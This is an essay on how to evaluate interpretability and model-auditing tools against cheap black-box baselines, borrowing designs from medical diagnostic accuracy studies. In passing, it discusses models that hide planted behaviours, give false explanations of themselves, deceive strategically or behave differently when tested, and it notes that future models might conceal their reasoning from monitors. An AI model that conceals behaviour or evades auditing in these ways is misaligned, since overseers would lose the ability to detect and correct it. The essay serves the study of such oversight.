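In most hospitals, magnetic resonance imaging replaced myelography, an X-ray technique, for spinal cord injuries because it is simpler, safer and more detailed. To justify replacing one test with another, researchers preferably give both tests and the reference standard to the same patients. They can sometimes save effort by giving the reference standard only to patients who test positive on at least one test. Researchers did this in a study of two tests for cervical disease. They couldn't calculate either test's sensitivity because they hadn't checked the women who tested negative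 on both, but they could still show which test found more true cases and which gave more false positives.

Using a screen to decide who needs an existing test is called triage. For example, doctors use the Ottawa ankle rules to decide who needs an X-ray for a suspected fracture. The rules don't have to be as accurate as an X-ray, as long as they rarely miss a fracture and spare many people the X-ray. Similarly, suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations with a language model are harmful, and a cheap screen flags 95 of these and 360 of the rest. The expensive test then has to examine only 455 conversations. The screen misses five harmful ones, but the expensive test might have missed some of them too. Triage loses only the harmful conversations that the screen clears and the expensive test would have caught, so researchers can concentrate on checking conversations that the screen clears and the expensive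 test flags.

For language models, the screening test may be a white-box tool, like the probe in Google's system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

An add-on test comes after the existing ones. Doctors may use positron emission tomography (PET), an expensive scan, only for cancer patients in whom ultrasound and computed tomography found no spread. To count the extra cancers PET finds and the extra false alarms it raises, researchers need to study only those patients and verify only the positive PET results. Other add-on tests remove false alarms. When family doctors screen for depression with two questions, adding a third question about whether the patient wants help improves specificity without lowering sensitivity.

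White-box tools are often add-ons to questioning, so the relevant cases are the models whose behaviour questioning failed to reveal. A high success rate on models that readily admit their behaviour is weak evidence of a tool's value in this role. If questioning is to replace a white-box tool altogether, it has to match the tool on every kind of model the investigator will examine.

### When the reference standard is wrong

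Every calculation of sensitivity or specificity assumes that the reference standard is right. If researchers instead compare a new test with an ordinary older one, they learn only how often the two agree. In the FDA's example, the old and new tests agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about seven of those 211. A better new test would disagree with the old one wherever the old one was wrong, so it would look worse than it is.

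Some researchers have tried to fix this by using a more accurate test to settle only the disagreements, and then correcting the old test's results. The FDA rejects this practice because it doesn't catch cases where both tests are wrong. In the FDA's example, the correction raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise it, because the correction can only turn disagreements into agreements.

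*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses a hypothetical example to show how much an imperfect reference test can distort the measured accuracy of a new test. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have typhoid. The reference test detects only 100 of them but raises no false alarms. The new test detects 80% of typhoid cases and correctly clears 90% of the other patients. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the new test flags 80 of the 100 cases the reference detected, so its measured sensitivity is correct. But it also flags 80 of the 100 cases the reference missed, and these count as false alarms. Its measured specificity is therefore 82% instead of 90%.

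If both tests tend to miss the same patients, the new one instead looks more sensitive than it is. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with typhoid, the new test flags 96 of the 100 known cases but only 64 of the 100 missed ones. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 96%, although it detects only 80% of all cases.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods of correcting such figures when researchers know the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity. In the typhoid example, researchers who know that the reference finds half of all cases can infer that it missed 100. If they assume that the new test detects the same share of the missed cases as of the known ones, they recover the right specificity when the two tests' mistakes are independent. When the mistakes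 are correlated, the correction gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 94%, both too high.

Mistakes are likely to be correlated when language models both make and judge the predictions, as when McKenzie and colleagues scored prompted models against labels from GPT-4o. Planting a behaviour in a model provides a more independent but imperfect reference, because training can also give the model unintended habits. A correct report of such a habit would look like a false alarm.

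When there is no trustworthy reference standard, *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) suggests using a "fair umpire", such as the patient's later health or response to treatment, to judge the cases where the tests disagree. The umpire can make mistakes, but it must not favour either test. This method can show which test is right more often, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of either test's sensitivity. There is still no formal guidance on when a new test should become the reference. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (White, Langendam and colleagues, August 2026), a review that screened 5,396 studies, found only 13 that addressed the question.

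In Cyberey and colleagues' study of credit decisions, steering (white-box) and changes to the stated gender (black-box) disagreed about bias, and applicants' first names served as something close to a fair umpire. Names are an input to the model, as stated gender is, so if using them as the umpire favoured either method, it was probably the black-box one. Their support for the white-box result is therefore more convincing.

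## How should interpretability methods be tested against cheap baselines?

Doctors choose the right comparison for a new test by deciding whether it will replace an existing test, be used before it to screen patients, or be used after it. Researchers testing an interpretability method can start in the same way. They can then design the rest of the study to avoid the problems that weakened earlier comparisons, such as giving investigators unequal information, using baselines that nobody had tried to improve, and testing too few models to tell a small gain from luck.

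### Deciding what the method is for

A developer might want a tool that finds behaviours that questioning misses, or one that replaces a slow round of questioning. Before seeing any results, researchers should write down the intended use, the measure of success and the smallest gain that would justify using the tool, because almost any tool looks good on some measure.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended tying every project to a proxy task, which researchers can score today and which tracks a goal they can't yet test, such as stopping future models from behaving differently under evaluation. The team recommended this after spending much of 2024 on SAEs and measuring progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations from a few features. It reduced the error but couldn't tell what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. It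 learned more from practical tasks such as classification. The team's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* adds that an objective task helps researchers find out whether an insight is true, but the insight is useful only if the task is a decent proxy for something that matters.

Some researchers object that predicting a model's behaviour isn't the same as understanding it. A 2025 position paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gives an example that supports them. A tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node holds a 1. Someone who believes only A matters will predict every output correctly, as will someone who believes only B matters. Both are wrong, but only an intervention can show this. If a researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but someone who believes only B matters would predict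 0.

Testing a claim about a mechanism requires questions about interventions, and the investigator has to commit to each prediction before anyone carries out the intervention. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let their predictors edit prompts or activations, because a predictor that could do so might have run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Questioning the model is a weak baseline for claims about mechanisms, since many mechanisms produce the same answers. A better baseline is another explanation of the same kind. For claims about behaviour, questioning is the right baseline and accuracy on new cases is the right measure.

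### Choosing cases with known answers

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what a tool should find, but planted behaviours differ from natural ones. *AuditBench* reports that results on models trained on invented documents often did not carry over to models trained on transcripts or given stronger concealment training. It recommends validating tools on many types of model, since nobody knows which type best resembles future models.

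Zhong and colleagues defend simple planted rules by arguing that a method that performs poorly on a short rule about ten labelled fields is unlikely to work in a real audit. This is reasonable if the artificial task is easier in every respect, but it may not be, because training a model to follow the rule can also make it a poor match for an SAE built for the original version.

Researchers can also establish the truth about natural behaviours by experiment. For each prompt edit, Karvonen and colleagues wrote a claim that the edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims came from edits that an investigator had considered promising enough to try, so predictors couldn't dismiss them as implausible. All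 three tools in the study had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier work, but none improved predictions about these natural ones. A method should therefore succeed on both planted and natural behaviours before anyone recommends it for ordinary models.

People may also tune their methods to any fixed set of cases. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail on strategic deception. Google DeepMind also criticises the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which human teams looked for a hidden objective. The teams received a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

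As a precaution, a separate group can plant behaviours that the method's developers never see, and replace them after each round. Replacing them also matters because a newer investigator model may have been trained on text about public test models. But secrecy can't fix a task that measures the wrong thing, since the bad lie detector would also do well on a private collection of admissions.

### Five arms and one transcript

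Researchers then run the investigation several times for each case, starting afresh and giving the investigator different information each time. Each of these conditions is called an arm, as in a clinical trial. The following table uses invented results to show what each arm contributes. The success rate is the share of hidden behaviours that the investigator identifies.

| Arm | Information | Success rate |
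|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | A few of the model's answers | 62% |
| Best questioning | The same answers, plus the results of the best black-box method | 75% |
| Tool alone | The same answers, plus the tool's readouts | 74% |
| Questioning plus tool | All of the above | 80% |
| Questioning plus placebo | The questioning results, plus irrelevant readouts | 74% |

Compared with examples alone, questioning adds 13 points, the tool adds 12, and both together add 18. The tool therefore adds only 5 points for an investigator who can already question the model, but a study without a questioning arm would report 12. The combined gain is less than the 25-point sum, so some of what questioning and the tool reveal probably overlaps. Pando can't measure this overlap because none of its standard arms combined an explanation with a white-box tool.

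Every arm should use the same investigator, instructions and starting transcript. Otherwise, one arm's gain might come from better prompts. This may have happened in AuditBench, where only the black-box tools had a separate model writing varied prompts. Researchers should also record the model's activations while it answers the questions from the arm with the best questioning, because an auditor in practice would have both the good questions and the activations.

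Researchers can pick the best questioning method by trying prefill, repeated sampling, varied prompts and edits on a separate set of development models. They should choose between versions of the white-box tool on the same set. If they choose on the test cases instead, the side that tried more versions is more likely to win by luck. Researchers should also put some effort into the examples-alone arm. Alongside the language-model investigator, Zhong and colleagues tested a simple program that copies the model's answer to the most similar known case. If an elaborate method can't beat such a program, researchers can tell that something is wrong without running the other arms.

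### Matching money, time and tuning

Testing on a fixed transcript shows whether the readouts contain useful information, but not whether they are worth buying, because the investigator could have spent the same money on more questions. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with equal budgets. With $10 per audit, for example, one investigator could spend it all on questions while another spends $7 on questions and $3 on readouts. The cost of building the tool also counts. A tool that costs $20,000 to build and is expected to be used in 1,000 audits adds $20 to the cost of each.

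Google DeepMind advises an approach it calls minimalism, in which researchers first try prompting, reading the written reasoning, steering and probing, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. One reason is that every extra component adds another setting to choose and more places for bugs, which is a particular problem with large models. The team's main example is Anthropic's work on suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Despite years of research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the best method was a steering direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so the simplest adequate method may be a white-box one.

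How well each method is tuned can affect a comparison as much as its budget does. AuditBench had to filter raw white-box output several times before investigators could use it, so a comparison with an untuned tool would have been unfair. The baseline needs tuning too, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that promising results for SAEs disappeared when they improved the ordinary probes.

Karvonen and colleagues made their negative result more convincing by tuning the tools extensively. They revised the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They also repeated the experiment with predictors from three companies. The tools still gave no benefit, and this can't be blamed on a lack of tuning. The same reasoning applied to Meehl's clinicians when they had extra information and still lost. But if a tool wins after this much tuning,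 researchers have to put the same effort into questioning before crediting the tool.

### Placebos and the dead salmon

A white-box tool gives the investigator more text to read and perhaps a hint about what kind of answer to expect. Either might change the success rate even if the readouts contained no information about the model. The placebo arm tests for this by supplying readouts of the same length and format that are unrelated to the behaviour under investigation. Researchers can take them from another test model, from the same model before anyone planted the behaviour, or from a network with random weights. For a tool that scores fields, such as gradient attribution, they can shuffle the scores among the fields.

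The choice of placebo affects the result. An investigator may recognise output from a random network as nonsense and ignore it, but output from another test model looks plausible and can mislead. In the study by Cywiński and colleagues, the auditor was far less accurate with readouts from a model without the secret than with no readouts. A tool can easily beat such a harmful placebo, so it also has to beat questioning alone. In the invented results, the placebo arm is within a point of questioning alone, so the 5-point gain probably comes from the content of the readouts. If the placebo arm had also reached 80%, the content would have added nothing.

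Random networks are more useful for testing the readouts themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some regions seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. At the 5% level, 600 tests should produce about 30 positive results by chance.

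The paper reports similar artefacts in interpretability. Other researchers had already found that SAEs produce seemingly interpretable features in networks with random weights, and that maps of which parts of an image matter can look plausible after someone randomises the network. The paper adds three experiments with probes. Each compares a trained network with 100 randomised versions of it and calculates

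*p* = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + the number of random networks).

If 3 of the 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about .04. With only 20 random networks, *p* can fall below the usual .05 threshold only if none of them matches the trained network.

The first experiment used film reviews and BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model distinguished positive from negative reviews much better than guessing would, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of the random networks. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks. The third tested whether Pythia-160M, another small model, represents where places are. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the vectors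 for the words in each place name, before the network had processed them. After random layers had processed these vectors, it still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

Probes succeed on random networks because a random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. If a review contains the word "terrible", some trace of it survives, and a probe can learn to use that trace. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore isn't evidence of anything the model learned to compute. BERT may still use sentiment, since its trained layers may contain the same information.

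A method that outperforms a random-network baseline may still reveal only what the model would have said if asked. A method can also outperform questioning without beating the random network. Laubrock's word counts, for example, recognised AI-written text much better than the models' own answers did, although they used no information about the models. Such a method is useful for classifying text, but it can't support a claim about what a model represents.

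### Varying honesty and the number of questions

An auditor rarely knows whether a model explains itself truthfully, so researchers should repeat the comparison with models that give true explanations, false ones and none. The results then show how common truthful models must be for questioning to work better. In Pando, prefill was right 81.8% of the time when models gave true reasons and 73.1% when they gave false ones. RelP, the best gradient method, was right 79.4% and 78.7% of the time, respectively. If a share *q* of the models an auditor meets are truthful and the rest give false reasons, prefill's expected accuracy is 73.1 + 8.7*q* and RelP's is 78.7 + 0.7*q*. An auditor who has to choose one method for all models should therefore prefer prefill if *q* is above about 0.7. The accuracy figures have margins of error of about two points, so this threshold is rough.

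Tests should also vary the number of questions, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many answers a tool can replace. If an investigator with the tool and 10 answers does as well as one with 30 answers and no tool, the tool replaces 20 answers, and a developer can compare its price with the price of getting those answers.

These variations partly answer the objection that today's baselines may stop working on later models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) says that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks would, in the near term, rely mainly on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as situations become more adversarial. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that people who don't know why a safety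 method works can't tell when it will stop working, and compares using such a method to fixing software by changing settings until the bug disappears.

Testing a tool on models that lie or explain nothing shows what it contributes when questioning gets worse, but only for today's models. A future model might hide its reasoning in ways that nobody has planted, and its activations might also be harder to read. It therefore makes sense to repeat the whole comparison on each new generation of models and to keep developing tools that don't yet beat the baselines. A tool's expected advantage on future models is a reason to fund it, but not to rely on it now.

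### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a 5-point gain from adding a tool to questioning, and expect exactly one of the two arms to be right in 30% of cases. As in McNemar's test, only these cases affect the difference. For a gain of 5 points, the combined arm has to be the only one that is right in 17.5% of cases, and questioning alone in 12.5%. If δ is the gain and ψ is the share of cases where the arms disagree, the required number of cases is approximately

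*n* = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of detecting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size if it exists. With ψ = .30 and δ = .05, the formula gives about 940 cases. If the gain is exactly 5 points, the arms' results will differ on about 282 of them, split roughly 165 to 117, and the 95% confidence interval will run from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. With only 100 cases, it would run from about −6 to 16.

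Small gains take many more cases to detect than large ones. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 230 cases, while a 2-point gain takes nearly 5,900. Researchers need fewer cases when the methods usually agree. If the methods disagree on only 10% of cases, about 310 cases are enough to detect a 5-point gain.

The formula assumes independent cases, but repeated runs on one model are not independent. If an SAE happens to have a clear feature for one model's planted behaviour, the tool will tend to help in every run on that model. Repeating the investigation reduces the effect of chance variation between runs, but it doesn't show whether the tool would help with other models.

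Let ρ be the correlation between runs on the same model in how much the tool helps. With *m* runs per model, the effective number of independent cases is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. AuditBench has 56 models with 16 runs each, or 896 runs per condition. If ρ is .5, those runs are equivalent to only 896/8.5, or about 105 independent cases, and even unlimited runs on the same models would be equivalent to only 112. At that correlation, researchers would need about 500 models with 16 runs each to match 940 independent cases. They may need even more, because AuditBench's models share 14 behaviours.

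When each model yields a percentage instead of a single verdict, researchers can count each model as one case. They calculate the difference between the two arms for each model, then the standard deviation, *s*, of those differences. Detecting a gain of δ takes about 7.85*s*²/δ² models. If *s* is 20 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 126 models, so Pando's 240 models for each kind of explanation would be enough. The 90 predictions for each model make its percentage more precise but don't count as 90 cases.

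Natural behaviours are a cheaper source of cases. Each investigation by the method of Karvonen and colleagues costs one or two dollars, so 940 would cost about $940 to $1,880, before the cost of testing the tools. An investigation yields up to four claims, but these concern the same behaviour, so they aren't independent cases. If all the behaviours come from one model, the result applies only to that model.

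### Reporting the result

The main result should be the paired difference between questioning plus the tool and questioning alone, with a confidence interval. Researchers should also report how many cases each arm got right that the other got wrong, because a tool that finds 40 new behaviours and causes the investigator to miss 40 others has an average effect of zero. Such a tool could still be useful to an auditor who runs both kinds of investigation. To show that questioning is good enough to replace a tool, the interval has to lie within a margin chosen in advance, as in non-inferiority trials in medicine.

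Researchers who compare many tools should choose one main comparison beforehand or correct for the number of tests. If they run twelve independent tests at the 5% significance level, each comparing a useless tool with questioning, there is a 46% chance that at least one difference will be significant.

A test should report the tool's cost alongside its gain. In the invented results, the tool finds 5 more behaviours in every 100 audits. If its readouts cost $3 per audit, each additional behaviour costs $60. Based on the confidence interval for 940 cases, this cost could range from about $35 to $200. Whether that is a good price depends on the behaviour, since a developer might pay it to find sabotaged code but not to find excessive use of tables.

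In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues give a checklist for making interpretability research more useful. They ask researchers to define a goal, identify who will use the result, propose a concrete action, test it, and work with realistic models and data. They also say that a successful method should beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across different models, leave unrelated abilities intact, and give explanations that its audience can use. They object that interpretability researchers often grade "on a curve", comparing their methods only with one another.

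That criticism fits much of the evidence on SAEs, and the checklist is a good guide to choosing a project. It is less complete as an experimental design, since it doesn't require equal budgets or a placebo. A method could therefore satisfy it by beating a badly chosen prompt. The checklist is also too strict for tools that supplement questioning, which don't need to beat prompting as long as adding them improves on prompting alone.

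### Room for research that does not win yet

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to Google DeepMind's approach in a comment on the post. He argued that choosing projects by their expected impact, or by whether they will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important scientific discoveries. Such discoveries often come from curiosity and a desire to find deep truths, and their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could not have known how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had invented the theories, and they might never have started if they had considered only plans with a foreseeable payoff.

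Ngo later explained that he wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeds, let people know beforehand that a safety method will work. He thinks engineering without such knowledge depends on luck. He also worries that pragmatic interpretability will drift from making models safer towards collecting evidence to persuade politicians and the leaders of AI companies. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risk even if nobody can be sure of this beforehand.

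*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, makes a different criticism. It distinguishes learning about a model from improving a practical result. Studying internals takes extra work, but reviewers compare the results with those of black-box methods that don't require it. The post argues that projects then survive by improving practical results, whether or not they teach anyone how the model works, and that such improvements eventually become the only recognised form of progress. It gives the example of the natural language autoencoder, which it argues could fail at both aims. Nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had, which would also make the autoencoder a poor safety monitor. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the practical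 result.

Both criticisms apply to the protocol described above. An early theory offers no tool to test in any arm, and matching budgets penalizes a new method for the resources that working with internals requires. Measuring the information in a readout separately from its practical value helps a little. A method that beats its placebo but not questioning has detected something real about the model, and researchers can report this as one kind of success. But this is far from the understanding that Ngo wants, and a funding agency that looks only at the final comparison would ignore this result.

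Baseline tests are best used to decide which methods to rely on and which claims to believe, not as a condition for starting research. The proposals for stricter testing mostly allow for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it. It advises exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm what the researchers think they have found. Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. In one project, the team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's assistant character is before arriving at anything testable.

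Two weeks is too short for some ideas. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging attempts at full understanding by separate measures, such as whether a model still performs a behaviour after researchers disable everything outside the circuit that supposedly explains it. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these measures, but there has been real progress on weaker ones. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while newer models trained to be easier to interpret need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. Researchers can use these measures to show progress on ambitious work before it has any practical use, but not to show that it will ever have one.

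Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, defends such research with the story of Galileo's telescope. Venetian glassmakers around 1600 were making useful spectacles, but Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky for no practical reason and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was hoping to settle a great dispute about the Earth's place in the universe, not acting out of idle curiosity, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. Galileo had also tested the telescope against a simple baseline, the naked eye. He had shown the Venetian Senate ships that would not be visible without it for hours, so anyone who doubted the telescope could check it by waiting for the ships to arrive.
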